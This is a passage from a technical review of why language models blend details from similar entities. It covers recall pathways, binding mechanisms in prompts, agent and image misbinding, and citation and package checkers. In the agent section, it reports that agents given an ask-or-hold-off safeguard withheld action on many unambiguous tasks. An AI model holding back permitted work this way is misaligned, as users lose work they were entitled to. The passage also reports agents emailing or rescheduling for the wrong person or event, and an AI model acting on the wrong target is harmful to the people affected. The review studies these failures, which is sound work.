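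"Japanese" is a single wrong detail, so it isn't a full blend. The model also didn't simply copy one of Honda's attributes, since Honda has no original language. Still, the experiment shows that a model can take the type of answer from one place and its content from another. It doesn't show that a stored neighbour can supply the content when nothing in the prompt mentions that neighbour.

### Evidence for competing pathways

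In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation, in which a strong association overrides the details of the prompt. In one example, the model answers Elon Musk when the right answer is Elon Ganor. They argue that "Elon" and "tech" activate a fast association with Musk, which overpowers the slower processing needed to take the whole name into account. This error is a whole-item swap, but the same process could produce a blend if it affected only one detail.

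Their method combines several interpretability tools to draw a network of the concepts active in a model, with a strength for each connection. They then calculate

$$\text{DSS} = \frac{\text{total strength of the correct pathways}}{\text{total strength of all active pathways}}$$

A distributional semantics strength (DSS) score near 1 means the correct interpretation dominates. Models with lower average scores made more errors, with a correlation of −0.863.

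Part of this correlation is built into the measure. The score is low whenever wrong associations are strong compared with the right one, and Bhatia and colleagues say these strengths directly shape the output. A low score may therefore describe an error more than explain it. The correlation is also based on averages across models, and a more capable model could have stronger correct associations and fewer errors without one causing the other.

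The abstract calls the method's result a "causal map", but the paper's limitations section says that the researchers have not causally isolated the two pathways, and calls their view a "testable hypothesis". Some of the tools change hidden states to measure the effect, but that does not establish that one pathway overpowered the other. A better test would be to weaken only the association between "Elon" and Musk, then check whether the model names Ganor.

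The evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model's processing is also weaker than it appears. The main text reports close agreement between the scoring and human judgements (r = 0.92), but according to the appendix, that figure comes from a panel of five language models, and the human check was small and informal.

### Missing facts and failed recall

Before asking why a model mixed up a detail, it helps to know whether the model had stored the right one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model an article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at either task in most of its attempts.

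They then asked four questions without providing the article. Two followed the direction of the text, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?", and two reversed it, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model had to answer all four correctly to count as recalling the fact.

The strongest models tested, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 11 to 12 percent.

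Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model could pass the storage test on either of two tasks but had to pass all four recall questions. A model that passed each recall question 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would still fail at least one for 28 percent of facts. But the scoring does not explain why fame affects recall so much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-viewed articles, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed.

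Reasoning also helped mainly with facts the models had stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts that had failed the storage test. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model reach a fact it already has.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models struggle with reversed questions because they learn a one-way route from the subject to the attribute, which does not help when the question starts from the attribute. Results from Calderon and colleagues complicate this explanation. They found that models had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions, but no more trouble choosing them from a list of options. The models must therefore have stored something that connects the subject and attribute in both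 directions.

Asking a model repeatedly does not always reveal a stored fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports extreme cases in which a model's internal states identified the right answer perfectly, yet the model was unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

These models are missing few facts, so failed recall of stored facts creates more opportunities for interference than missing facts do. If a model has stored the chemist's birth year but the question activates it only weakly, the model may give the painter's year instead. A model that never learned the chemist's year could also give the painter's, or it could make one up. Calderon and colleagues did not report whether wrong answers were true of similar items, so their results show that failed recall is common but do not show that it usually produces blends.

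### Why a model answers when it could decline

A model that cannot recall a detail could leave it out or say that it doesn't know. It seems to answer anyway partly because it recognises the name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how models recognise basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, one feature was active mainly for known items and another mainly for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

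These features influence whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-item feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question in a set about unknown items. Deleting that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-item feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

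When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-item feature, the later attention heads that extract attributes drew less on the subject's name. Familiarity therefore seems to affect how much information a model takes from the name, as well as whether it answers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with a user, features that lead to a refusal are active by default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed those features, and the model said it could not find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball".

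The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team. Activating the known-answer features made it invent a paper by him.

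The user supplied Karpathy's name and the model added only the title, so the error is closer to a whole-item swap than to a blend. Lindsey and colleagues traced why the model gave a title instead of omitting it, but not why it chose that one, which they describe as a reasonable guess.

It also covers only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

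If recognition works this way in general, models should be especially prone to blending errors about people who share a famous person's name. A model would treat an obscure man called Michael Jordan as familiar until something in the prompt distinguished him from the basketball player. Even with no facts about the man, it might answer using the player's. Neither team tested namesakes.

Leaving one detail out of a longer answer may also work differently from declining a question. Lindsey and colleagues examined refusals at the first word of the reply, where the model begins "I apologize". In a biography, the model includes or omits a birth year after it has started writing. Recognising the name is little help at that point, because the name is just as familiar whether or not the model has stored the year.

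### How often models guess

Testers can also measure how often a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, does this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining. It calls this share the "hallucination rate".

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy, however, does not measure how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for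 accuracy on a revised version of the test, but that ranking counts only correct answers.

The rate also does not give the total number of errors. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 percent of the rest makes 21 errors, while a model that answers 20 correctly and guesses on 30 percent of the rest makes 24.

These figures measure guessing rather than blending, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model made it up or took it from a similar item. The questions also have short answers, so there is usually only one detail to get wrong. A very low rate does show that a model can decline to answer almost every question it would otherwise get wrong.

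A model that readily declines to answer a whole question may still fill in every field of a biography or a citation. To compare blending with omission, a tester would have to ask for several details about people who have known neighbours, and record whether each detail was correct, borrowed, invented or missing. Asking for the same details in separate questions would show whether the model is less likely to leave out a detail once it has started a longer answer.

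## How models bind attributes to entities within a prompt

A model can also mix up facts stated in the prompt, even though it doesn't need to recall them. Researchers usually study this with short lists that put one object in each box, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The model then has to complete the sentence "Box Z contains the".

The right continuation is "coffee". To find it, the model has to link each box to its object as it reads, and researchers call this link a binding. The names of the boxes and objects aren't enough, since any object could be in any box, and stored facts don't help, because nothing in the training text links Box Z to coffee. If the binding fails, the model may answer "stone", which is in the prompt but belongs to a different box. Chiang and Lee's merged biography of Dick Hanley may have been a failure of this kind, since the prompt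 contained both men's dates.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks an entity and its attribute with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. On their account, Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. When the user asks which city Bob lives in, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag and names its capital.

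The main tests used a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. When the hidden states for "France" were replaced with those for the first country in a different prompt, the model placed Alice in the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. Changing the position information so that the two countries swapped places in the text hardly changed the answers, so the tag isn't just a word's position.

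Feng and Steinhardt then showed that the tag behaves like a vector added to the rest of the hidden state:

$$\text{entity: } f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is the entity (Alice), *a* is the attribute (France) and *k* is the number of the pair. The *f* terms represent the words themselves and the *b* terms are the tags. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts, then used that difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original prompt.

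| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed almost every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, tag differences estimated from questions about coloured shapes and fruit gave 71 and 80 percent accuracy, respectively, on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the task's own tags and 33 percent by chance. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model seemed to attach the attribute directly to the entity instead of using tags.

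This account predicts that a model will confuse two entities if their tags are too similar. When the researchers moved one tag close to the other in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as expected if the model were choosing between the two people's attributes at random.

Every entity in these experiments had a different name, so they did not cover people who share a name. If a prompt describes two men called Dick Hanley, the name will carry two tags. Even if the tags are easy to tell apart, the name alone won't show which man the user means.

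### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag mostly records order. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and analysed its hidden states for the box named in the question. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the middle layers, especially layer 8, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they were listed.

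They then shifted the hidden state for a question about the first box along that direction in equal steps. For the list coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat, the model answered as follows.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The third step repeated "map" and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so two steps can land in the same range, or one step can jump over a range. Over many prompts, three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. Dai and colleagues found similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

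The direction encodes a box's order in the list, not its distance into the text. Adding filler words before the list moved every box to a later token but hardly changed the boxes' values along the direction. The ordering also remained when the text mentioned the same boxes and objects without saying which object was in which box. The model therefore seems to use order as a proxy for which object is in which box, which works when each object appears next to its box.

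If a model reads this signal slightly wrongly, it should give the object from the next box. Errors would then come from neighbours in the list rather than from boxes or objects with similar meanings. But Dai and colleagues caused these errors by intervention and used only artificial lists, so they did not show that natural errors follow the same pattern.

### Three signals at once

Order becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models combine order with two other signals, and designed pairs of prompts to separate them. For example:

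- First prompt: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- Second prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The hidden state at the last token of the second prompt was copied and patched into the run on the first prompt. Each signal then leads to a different answer.

| Signal | What it carries over from the second prompt | Answer in the first prompt |
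|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | Nothing | Tea |

The model needs the reflexive signal because a token's hidden state can't contain information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea", so it needs a pointer from "tea" back to "Tim".

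With 20 groups of entities in the prompt, the positional signal controlled Gemma-2-2b's answers for groups at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of its answers for groups in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals determined many of the rest. When an answer matched none of the three signals, it was usually close to the position the positional signal indicated. The positional signal was more reliable in shorter lists, which explains why earlier studies of two or three pairs found that position was enough.

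Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula for the score of the answer in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

The three signals point to groups *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>*, and the *w* terms are the signals' weights. The positional term is a bell curve that also raises the scores of nearby groups, and its width σ is greatest in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely.

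Suppose the positional term gives the correct group 2 points and each neighbouring group 1.8, and the lexical term adds 3 points to the correct group. The correct group then leads by 3.2 points. Without the lexical term, its lead falls to 0.2, and a little noise could put a neighbour ahead.

In an ordinary prompt, all the signals point to the same group, and the models answered reliably when the researchers made two signals agree. The clustering around nearby groups is therefore a prediction for cases where the lexical and reflexive signals are weak, not a count of errors in ordinary prompts. Long texts may weaken those two signals. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical signal lost influence. The positional signal also became less precise, and it almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

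This could produce blends. If a long prompt described 20 people, a model writing about the tenth might take a birthplace from the eleventh and a birth year from the ninth. If it took every detail from the eleventh, the error would be a whole-item swap instead. The experiments cannot distinguish the two errors because each question was about only one detail.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate order and lexical signals in the calculation that determines which tokens attention draws on. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) suggests that the balance between these signals depends on training. A model trained on text alone relied mainly on position, while a version also trained on images relied mainly on matching content. However, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*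 (2026) cautions that estimating a binding signal from average differences, as its own experiments did, may miss information the model stores in a more complicated form.

### When the prompt changes a binding

Facts also change within real documents, for example when a person moves or an object changes hands. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of seven boxes followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, to test whether the models kept an up-to-date record of every box.

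When a prompt described which objects were in which boxes and then asked about one box, CodeLlama-13B apparently gathered the relevant facts only when it reached the question. At the last token of the question, probes could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where chance was about 50 percent. Probes for which box held each object mentioned in the prompt stayed below 30 percent accuracy, where chance was about 12 percent.

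The model also handled removals with a shortcut. It added a tag that suppressed the object as an answer in general, rather than deleting the link between the object and one box. Tang and colleagues confirmed that this shortcut leads to errors. For example, a model could leave an apple out of Box 2 because the prompt had removed an apple from Box 1. Binding failures can therefore cause omissions as well as false answers.

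### Slots for the current and previous entity

The studies above look for one binding at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can hold information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight fictional characters, each written to suggest one trait, such as patience or bravery. They then trained a probe that could learn several ways of reading the same trait.

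The probe found two main "slots" in the hidden state. At the end of each sentence about Bob, the current-entity slot contained Bob's trait, and the prior-entity slot contained the trait of the previous character, Alice. The two slots use largely separate directions, so the model represents "Bob is patient" quite differently from "the character before Bob is patient".

Bogdan and Lindsey used interventions to find out what each slot does. Patching the prior-entity slot changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?", and adding a conflicting trait to that slot made the model more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits. But patching the slot had virtually no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or for the tall character's name. For those questions, only changes to the current-entity slot mattered.

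If a model read the prior-entity slot by mistake, it would assign Bob the attribute of the character before him. The patching results suggest that this error is uncommon for simple questions, because the model does not use that slot to answer them. They also show that a hidden state can contain a neighbouring character's attribute without causing a mistake.

Models have more trouble when one word belongs to two bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, a model should answer "drinks". The answer "food" would combine parts of two true statements, "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on 400 such prompts, and larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, regularly failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly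 succeeded. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so length and vocabulary do not explain the failures.

### Errors without intervention

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models long streams of changing facts to see which errors the models made on their own. Each stream covered 46 categories, such as "visual art", and gave each category up to 300 values in turn, such as "impressionism" and later "baroque". The model had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. The researchers classified about 15,000 errors by 54 models.

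| Kind of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value not in the prompt | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Models gave outdated or premature values far more often than they borrowed from another category. However, the categories made such borrowing unlikely, since "harpsichord" is clearly not a kind of visual art. One chemist's birth year could easily be mistaken for another's, so a similar test with 46 people and their birth years would be a better test for blends.

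The missing answers are not good evidence of caution either. Only 8.6 percent of them contained an explicit refusal when the models had to give the latest value, and none did when the models had to give the first value.

### Agents that act on the wrong person or event

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as email or a calendar, so a binding error can lead it to message the wrong person. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as "email Alex about the launch". The models always chose the right tool, but under the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, event or document in 24 to 26 percent of runs.

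| Type of request | Wrong choices when the agent had to act |
|---|---|
| Only one possible match | 0% |
| Several document versions, accounts or near-duplicates | 0% |
| People or things with the same or similar names | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% |
| Depends on a date or on which event is meant | 90–100% |
| No way to tell which one the user means | 92–100% |

The last row doesn't measure confusion, because those tasks had no right choice and Babu and Indukuri counted any action as an error. In the tasks that depended on a date, models typically rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch event. Most of these errors are whole-item swaps, since the agent picks one real event and acts on it consistently.

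Two other methods let the agent ask a question or hold off. They eliminated wrong choices but cut the share of completed tasks from about 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 26 percent with the other. Only about 8 percent of the tasks were ambiguous, so the agents often held back when the request had a clear answer. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single possible match.

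An early error can also spread. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested eight models on 200 sequences of related steps. An agent might have to find a customer's account, add a note, change the renewal date and email the account's owner. Agents switched to a wrong account, event or other item in 18 percent of the sequences they had begun with the right one. In sequences with at least three scored actions, the error rate rose from 3 percent on the first two actions to 28 percent on the third.

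Such a switch produces something like a blend, because the agent might add a note to one customer's account and then change another's renewal date. Making the agent keep its first choice stopped the switching, but this is harmful when the first choice is wrong. To measure that harm, the researchers inserted a false statement into the conversation, saying that the agent had already identified the item and naming the wrong one.

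| Method | Wrong actions | Unnecessary questions | Sequences fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Keep the first choice | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| A second model rereads the request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

Keeping the first choice tripled wrong actions because it turned one mistake into a consistent swap of the whole item. A check by a small second model cut wrong actions by 79 percent but led to many more unnecessary questions.

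A wrong account can also lead the agent to the wrong owner. The account and owner then match, so checking them against each other would miss the error, and only a comparison with the original request would reveal it.

### Misbinding in images

Models that read images make a similar mistake when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. Suppose a photograph shows a red car, a white car and a blue car, from left to right. A model that says the leftmost car is white has given it another car's colour, while a model that says it is green has named a colour that none of the cars has. An ordinary accuracy score counts both answers as equally wrong.

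Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, built a test that separates the two. It has 9,580 questions about 524 images, with groups of three to six similar objects. The main measure is the misbinding rate:

$$\text{misbinding rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that fit another object in the group}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A second measure counts wrong answers that fit no object in the group. These are the closest to pure invention, although a model could also misjudge a colour. The table shows four of the seven models.

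| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding | Fits no object in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |

The five open models averaged 19.8 percent misbinding, and the two commercial models averaged 7.6 percent. In six of the seven models, misbinding was more common than answers that matched no object.

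The measure probably overstates misbinding. Almost a fifth of the questions ask where an object is, as in "Where is the red car?" Any wrong position in the row belongs to another car, so a wrong answer automatically counts as misbinding. A misjudged colour can also match another object's colour by chance.

An experiment with cropped images gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Xu and colleagues cropped each picture to the object in question, with a small margin, and reworded the questions to fit. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate on these questions fell from 34.3 to 15.2 percent, which suggests that the other objects had caused many of its errors. Gemini's rate rose from 7.2 to 9.0 percent even though the other objects were mostly out of view, so many of its apparent misbindings may be ordinary colour mistakes.

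About 81 percent of the misbindings matched an object next to the right one, compared with about 60 percent expected if the wrong object were chosen at random. The chance rate is this high because most groups in the test contain only three objects. The result seems to support the prediction that errors come from neighbours, but much less strongly than the 81 percent figure alone would suggest.

Asking the open model InternVL3-8B to list every object and its colour before answering lowered its misbinding rate from 14.0 to 9.7 percent and slightly improved its accuracy. The same request made LLaVA-1.5 much less accurate.

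### Why stored facts may fail differently

Bindings exist only in the model's hidden states, so they could fail for different reasons than stored facts do. In the experiments with lists, when the model gives a wrong item, it is most likely to be one near the right item in the text, even if the two have little in common. In theories of stored facts, the most likely wrong item is the one whose key overlaps most with the right item's key, regardless of order in the prompt.

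Failures may also differ in whether the model still encodes the correct binding. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found in *Legible Failures* that a probe can sometimes recover the correct binding from the hidden state when the model's answer is wrong. The study's prompts paired items at random, so the probe could not have been reading a stored fact.

Many answers depend on both bindings from the prompt and facts the model has stored. To say which city Bob lives in, Feng and Steinhardt's model had to link Bob to Thailand and then retrieve Bangkok as its capital. If it answered "Paris", it probably bound Bob to France, which is Alice's country, whereas if it answered "Hanoi", it probably bound Bob correctly but retrieved the capital of a similar country. Dai and colleagues left the interaction between bindings and stored facts to future work.

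One way to separate the two causes in a real blend is to shuffle the prompt's passages about several people and ask the model for the same biography again. If the borrowed details changed with the order, binding would be the more likely cause. If the model borrowed the same details from the same person every time, similarity between the two people would be a better explanation, though similarity could interfere with binding as well as recall.

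## Methods for detecting blended answers

Researchers in the binding experiments knew the right answer in advance. Someone reading a citation or a biography usually doesn't, so they need other evidence that its parts belong together. Public records are the best evidence where they exist. Without them, a checker can compare several answers from the same model or examine the model's hidden states.

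### Checking the parts together

In a fictional example, Lindqvist and Okafor published "Heat Flow in Thin Copper Films" in *Thermal Letters* in 2011. Moreau and Tanaka published "Heat Loss in Thin Silver Wires" in *Annals of Metals* in 2014. A model cites the copper paper but attributes it to Moreau and Tanaka.

| Part of the citation | Does it exist? | Matches the copper paper? | Matches the silver paper? |
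|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat Flow in Thin Copper Films" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moreau and Tanaka | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Thermal Letters* | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2011 | Yes | Yes | No |

When a citation combines parts of two real papers, a checker that looks up each part separately will miss the error, because every part exists. Searching for all the parts together exposes it, because neither paper matches them all.

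The joint check is still necessary when a reference has a working identifier. Some of the chimeric references İlter found carry the identifier of the real paper they distort, so a tool that checks only whether the identifier works will accept them.

### How citation checkers score a match

A strict joint check would also reject many honest citations that abbreviate a name or shorten a title. Automatic checkers therefore usually add up partial matches and set a threshold. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested one such tool on the website AtomGPT. A language model splits the citation into fields, and the tool searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for similar records. It then scores each candidate:

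$$S = 0.60\,s_{\text{title}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{authors}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{journal}}$$

Each similarity *s* runs from 0 to 100. The tool ignores the year, keeps the highest score, and labels the citation "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

Naser used a similar formula in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, with weights of 0.6 for the title and 0.2 each for the authors and the year. Naser's system "confirms" a citation that scores at least 80. The table applies both formulas to the copper paper, assuming that a wrong field scores zero.

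| Citation | Neralla and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|
| Every field correct | 100, verified | 100, confirmed |
| Authors from the silver paper | 75, partial | 80, confirmed |
| Journal and year from the silver paper | 85, verified | 80, confirmed |

Under both formulas, a correct title can make up for a borrowed detail. Naser's formula confirms any citation with a real title and the right year, regardless of which authors are listed. A validation of Naser's system did not expose this weakness. GPT-4.1-mini, with web search, judged all 75 confirmed citations in a sample to be real, along with 8 of 75 that the system had rejected.

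Neralla and colleagues ran their tool on the 100 false citations from NeurIPS papers that Ansari had classified. The tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Most of the 94 it did not verify were detectable from their author names. Author similarity averaged 8 out of 100 where the tool could extract the names, while title similarity averaged 62. Among the 28 partial matches, title similarity averaged 94, so a check on titles alone would have passed many of them.

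The six misses all had nearly perfect titles. Neralla and colleagues call two of them "Frankenstein" references, which combine fields from several real papers. One of these scored 100 because its title and authors matched a real paper and the tool had extracted no journal, so the error must have been in something the score did not cover. The author score, for example, counts only how many of the cited surnames appear on the real paper, so it does not penalise a missing co-author or a wrong first name.

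In two other misses, the tool could not extract any author names. When a field is missing, the tool substitutes the title's score, so the title counts twice. This avoids penalizing a citation for an omission, but it also lets the tool verify a citation without checking its authors. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight or refusing to verify any citation with a bad author match.

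### False alarms

The test by Neralla and colleagues contained only false citations, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five other tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a dead identifier.

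| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

These figures make the tools look better than they would on a list with fewer bad references, because almost a third of the references tested had problems. If only 10 of 1,000 references were bad and RefChecker performed as it did here, it would catch all or nearly all of them but also flag about 500 sound ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. The exact rates are uncertain because the test set came from only three documents, but the tools are clearly better at choosing which references a person should check than at judging whether a reference is sound.

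Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to badly extracted PDF text, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Extraction faults also caused the false alarms in İlter's first audit. The number of flags in a paper helps to distinguish false alarms from real problems. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of language-processing conferences, found that when a paper had only a few unmatched titles, the flags were often false alarms, and recommends a closer look once a paper has three or four. However, this rule would miss many papers with false references, because most of them contained only a few.

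### When the record is missing or has several versions

A missing record can make a sound citation look invented. If Semantic Scholar returns nothing, perhaps because the service is busy, AtomGPT's tool gives the citation a score of zero. Denny and colleagues found no automatic match for 239 of 904 references that seemed to cite computing education research. They treated these only as possible inventions and searched for each by hand. A second reviewer checked those that still had no credible record.

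Even a good lookup service has gaps. Rao and Callison-Burch requested records for 1,131 published versions of papers that they knew existed, and got usable records for 84 percent of them. In medicine they got usable records for only 49 percent, partly because of paywalls.

Many papers have more than one correct record. In Rao and Callison-Burch's initial sample, 13 percent of papers had both a preprint and a published version, and in quantum computing 45 percent did. A checker with only the journal record will reject a correct citation of the preprint, while one that accepts any field from either version will pass a citation that mixes them. Rao and Callison-Burch avoided both problems by collecting a separate record for each version.

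Researchers also disagree on whether an omission should count as an error. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, treats an author list with a missing name as hallucinated. Denny and colleagues counted an error only when a detail was provably false, so a missing author or journal did not qualify. Their rule is better for studying blends, since leaving out an author does not add a detail from another source.

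Once a checker has found the right record, copying the entire record is safer than correcting one field at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches the publisher's record by its identifier, then had the models revise their references to match. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. The revision introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 4.8 percent when the model searched and revised in a single step. Copying removes any mixture of fields, but if the model has identified the wrong paper, the result is a whole-item swap, in which the entire reference describes that wrong paper.

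### How package checkers combine a registry with other evidence

Hillah and colleagues describe a checker for Python packages that works in four steps:

1. Extract the package names from the code and drop those that come with Python itself.
2. Convert known loading names to installation names.
3. Look up each name on PyPI and flag any that is missing.
4. For a name that exists, check whether someone registered it in the past 180 days and whether it has only one release, no named author or almost no description.

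Each flag comes with a probability that the package is invented or suspicious. A missing package gets about 0.98, while a recent package with no named author gets 0.30. A company could therefore block missing packages automatically and send the others to a reviewer.

Hillah and colleagues chose 0.30 by judgement as their starting estimate of the share of bad cases, and designed it to change with experience. They treat it as ten earlier cases, three bad and seven good. If reviewers then clear 20 packages, the estimate falls to 3/(10 + 20), or 0.10.

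The registry check was run on 1,734 generated programs, 244 of which contained an invented package. It caught 88.1 percent of those 244, and 95.6 percent of its flags were correct. These rates are weak evidence of the check's general accuracy, because the answer key was also a PyPI lookup. Adding the checks on recent packages caught no more invented names and lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5 percent. All the extra flags were for two real packages that the prompts had asked for by name, so they are not evidence that the method catches blends.

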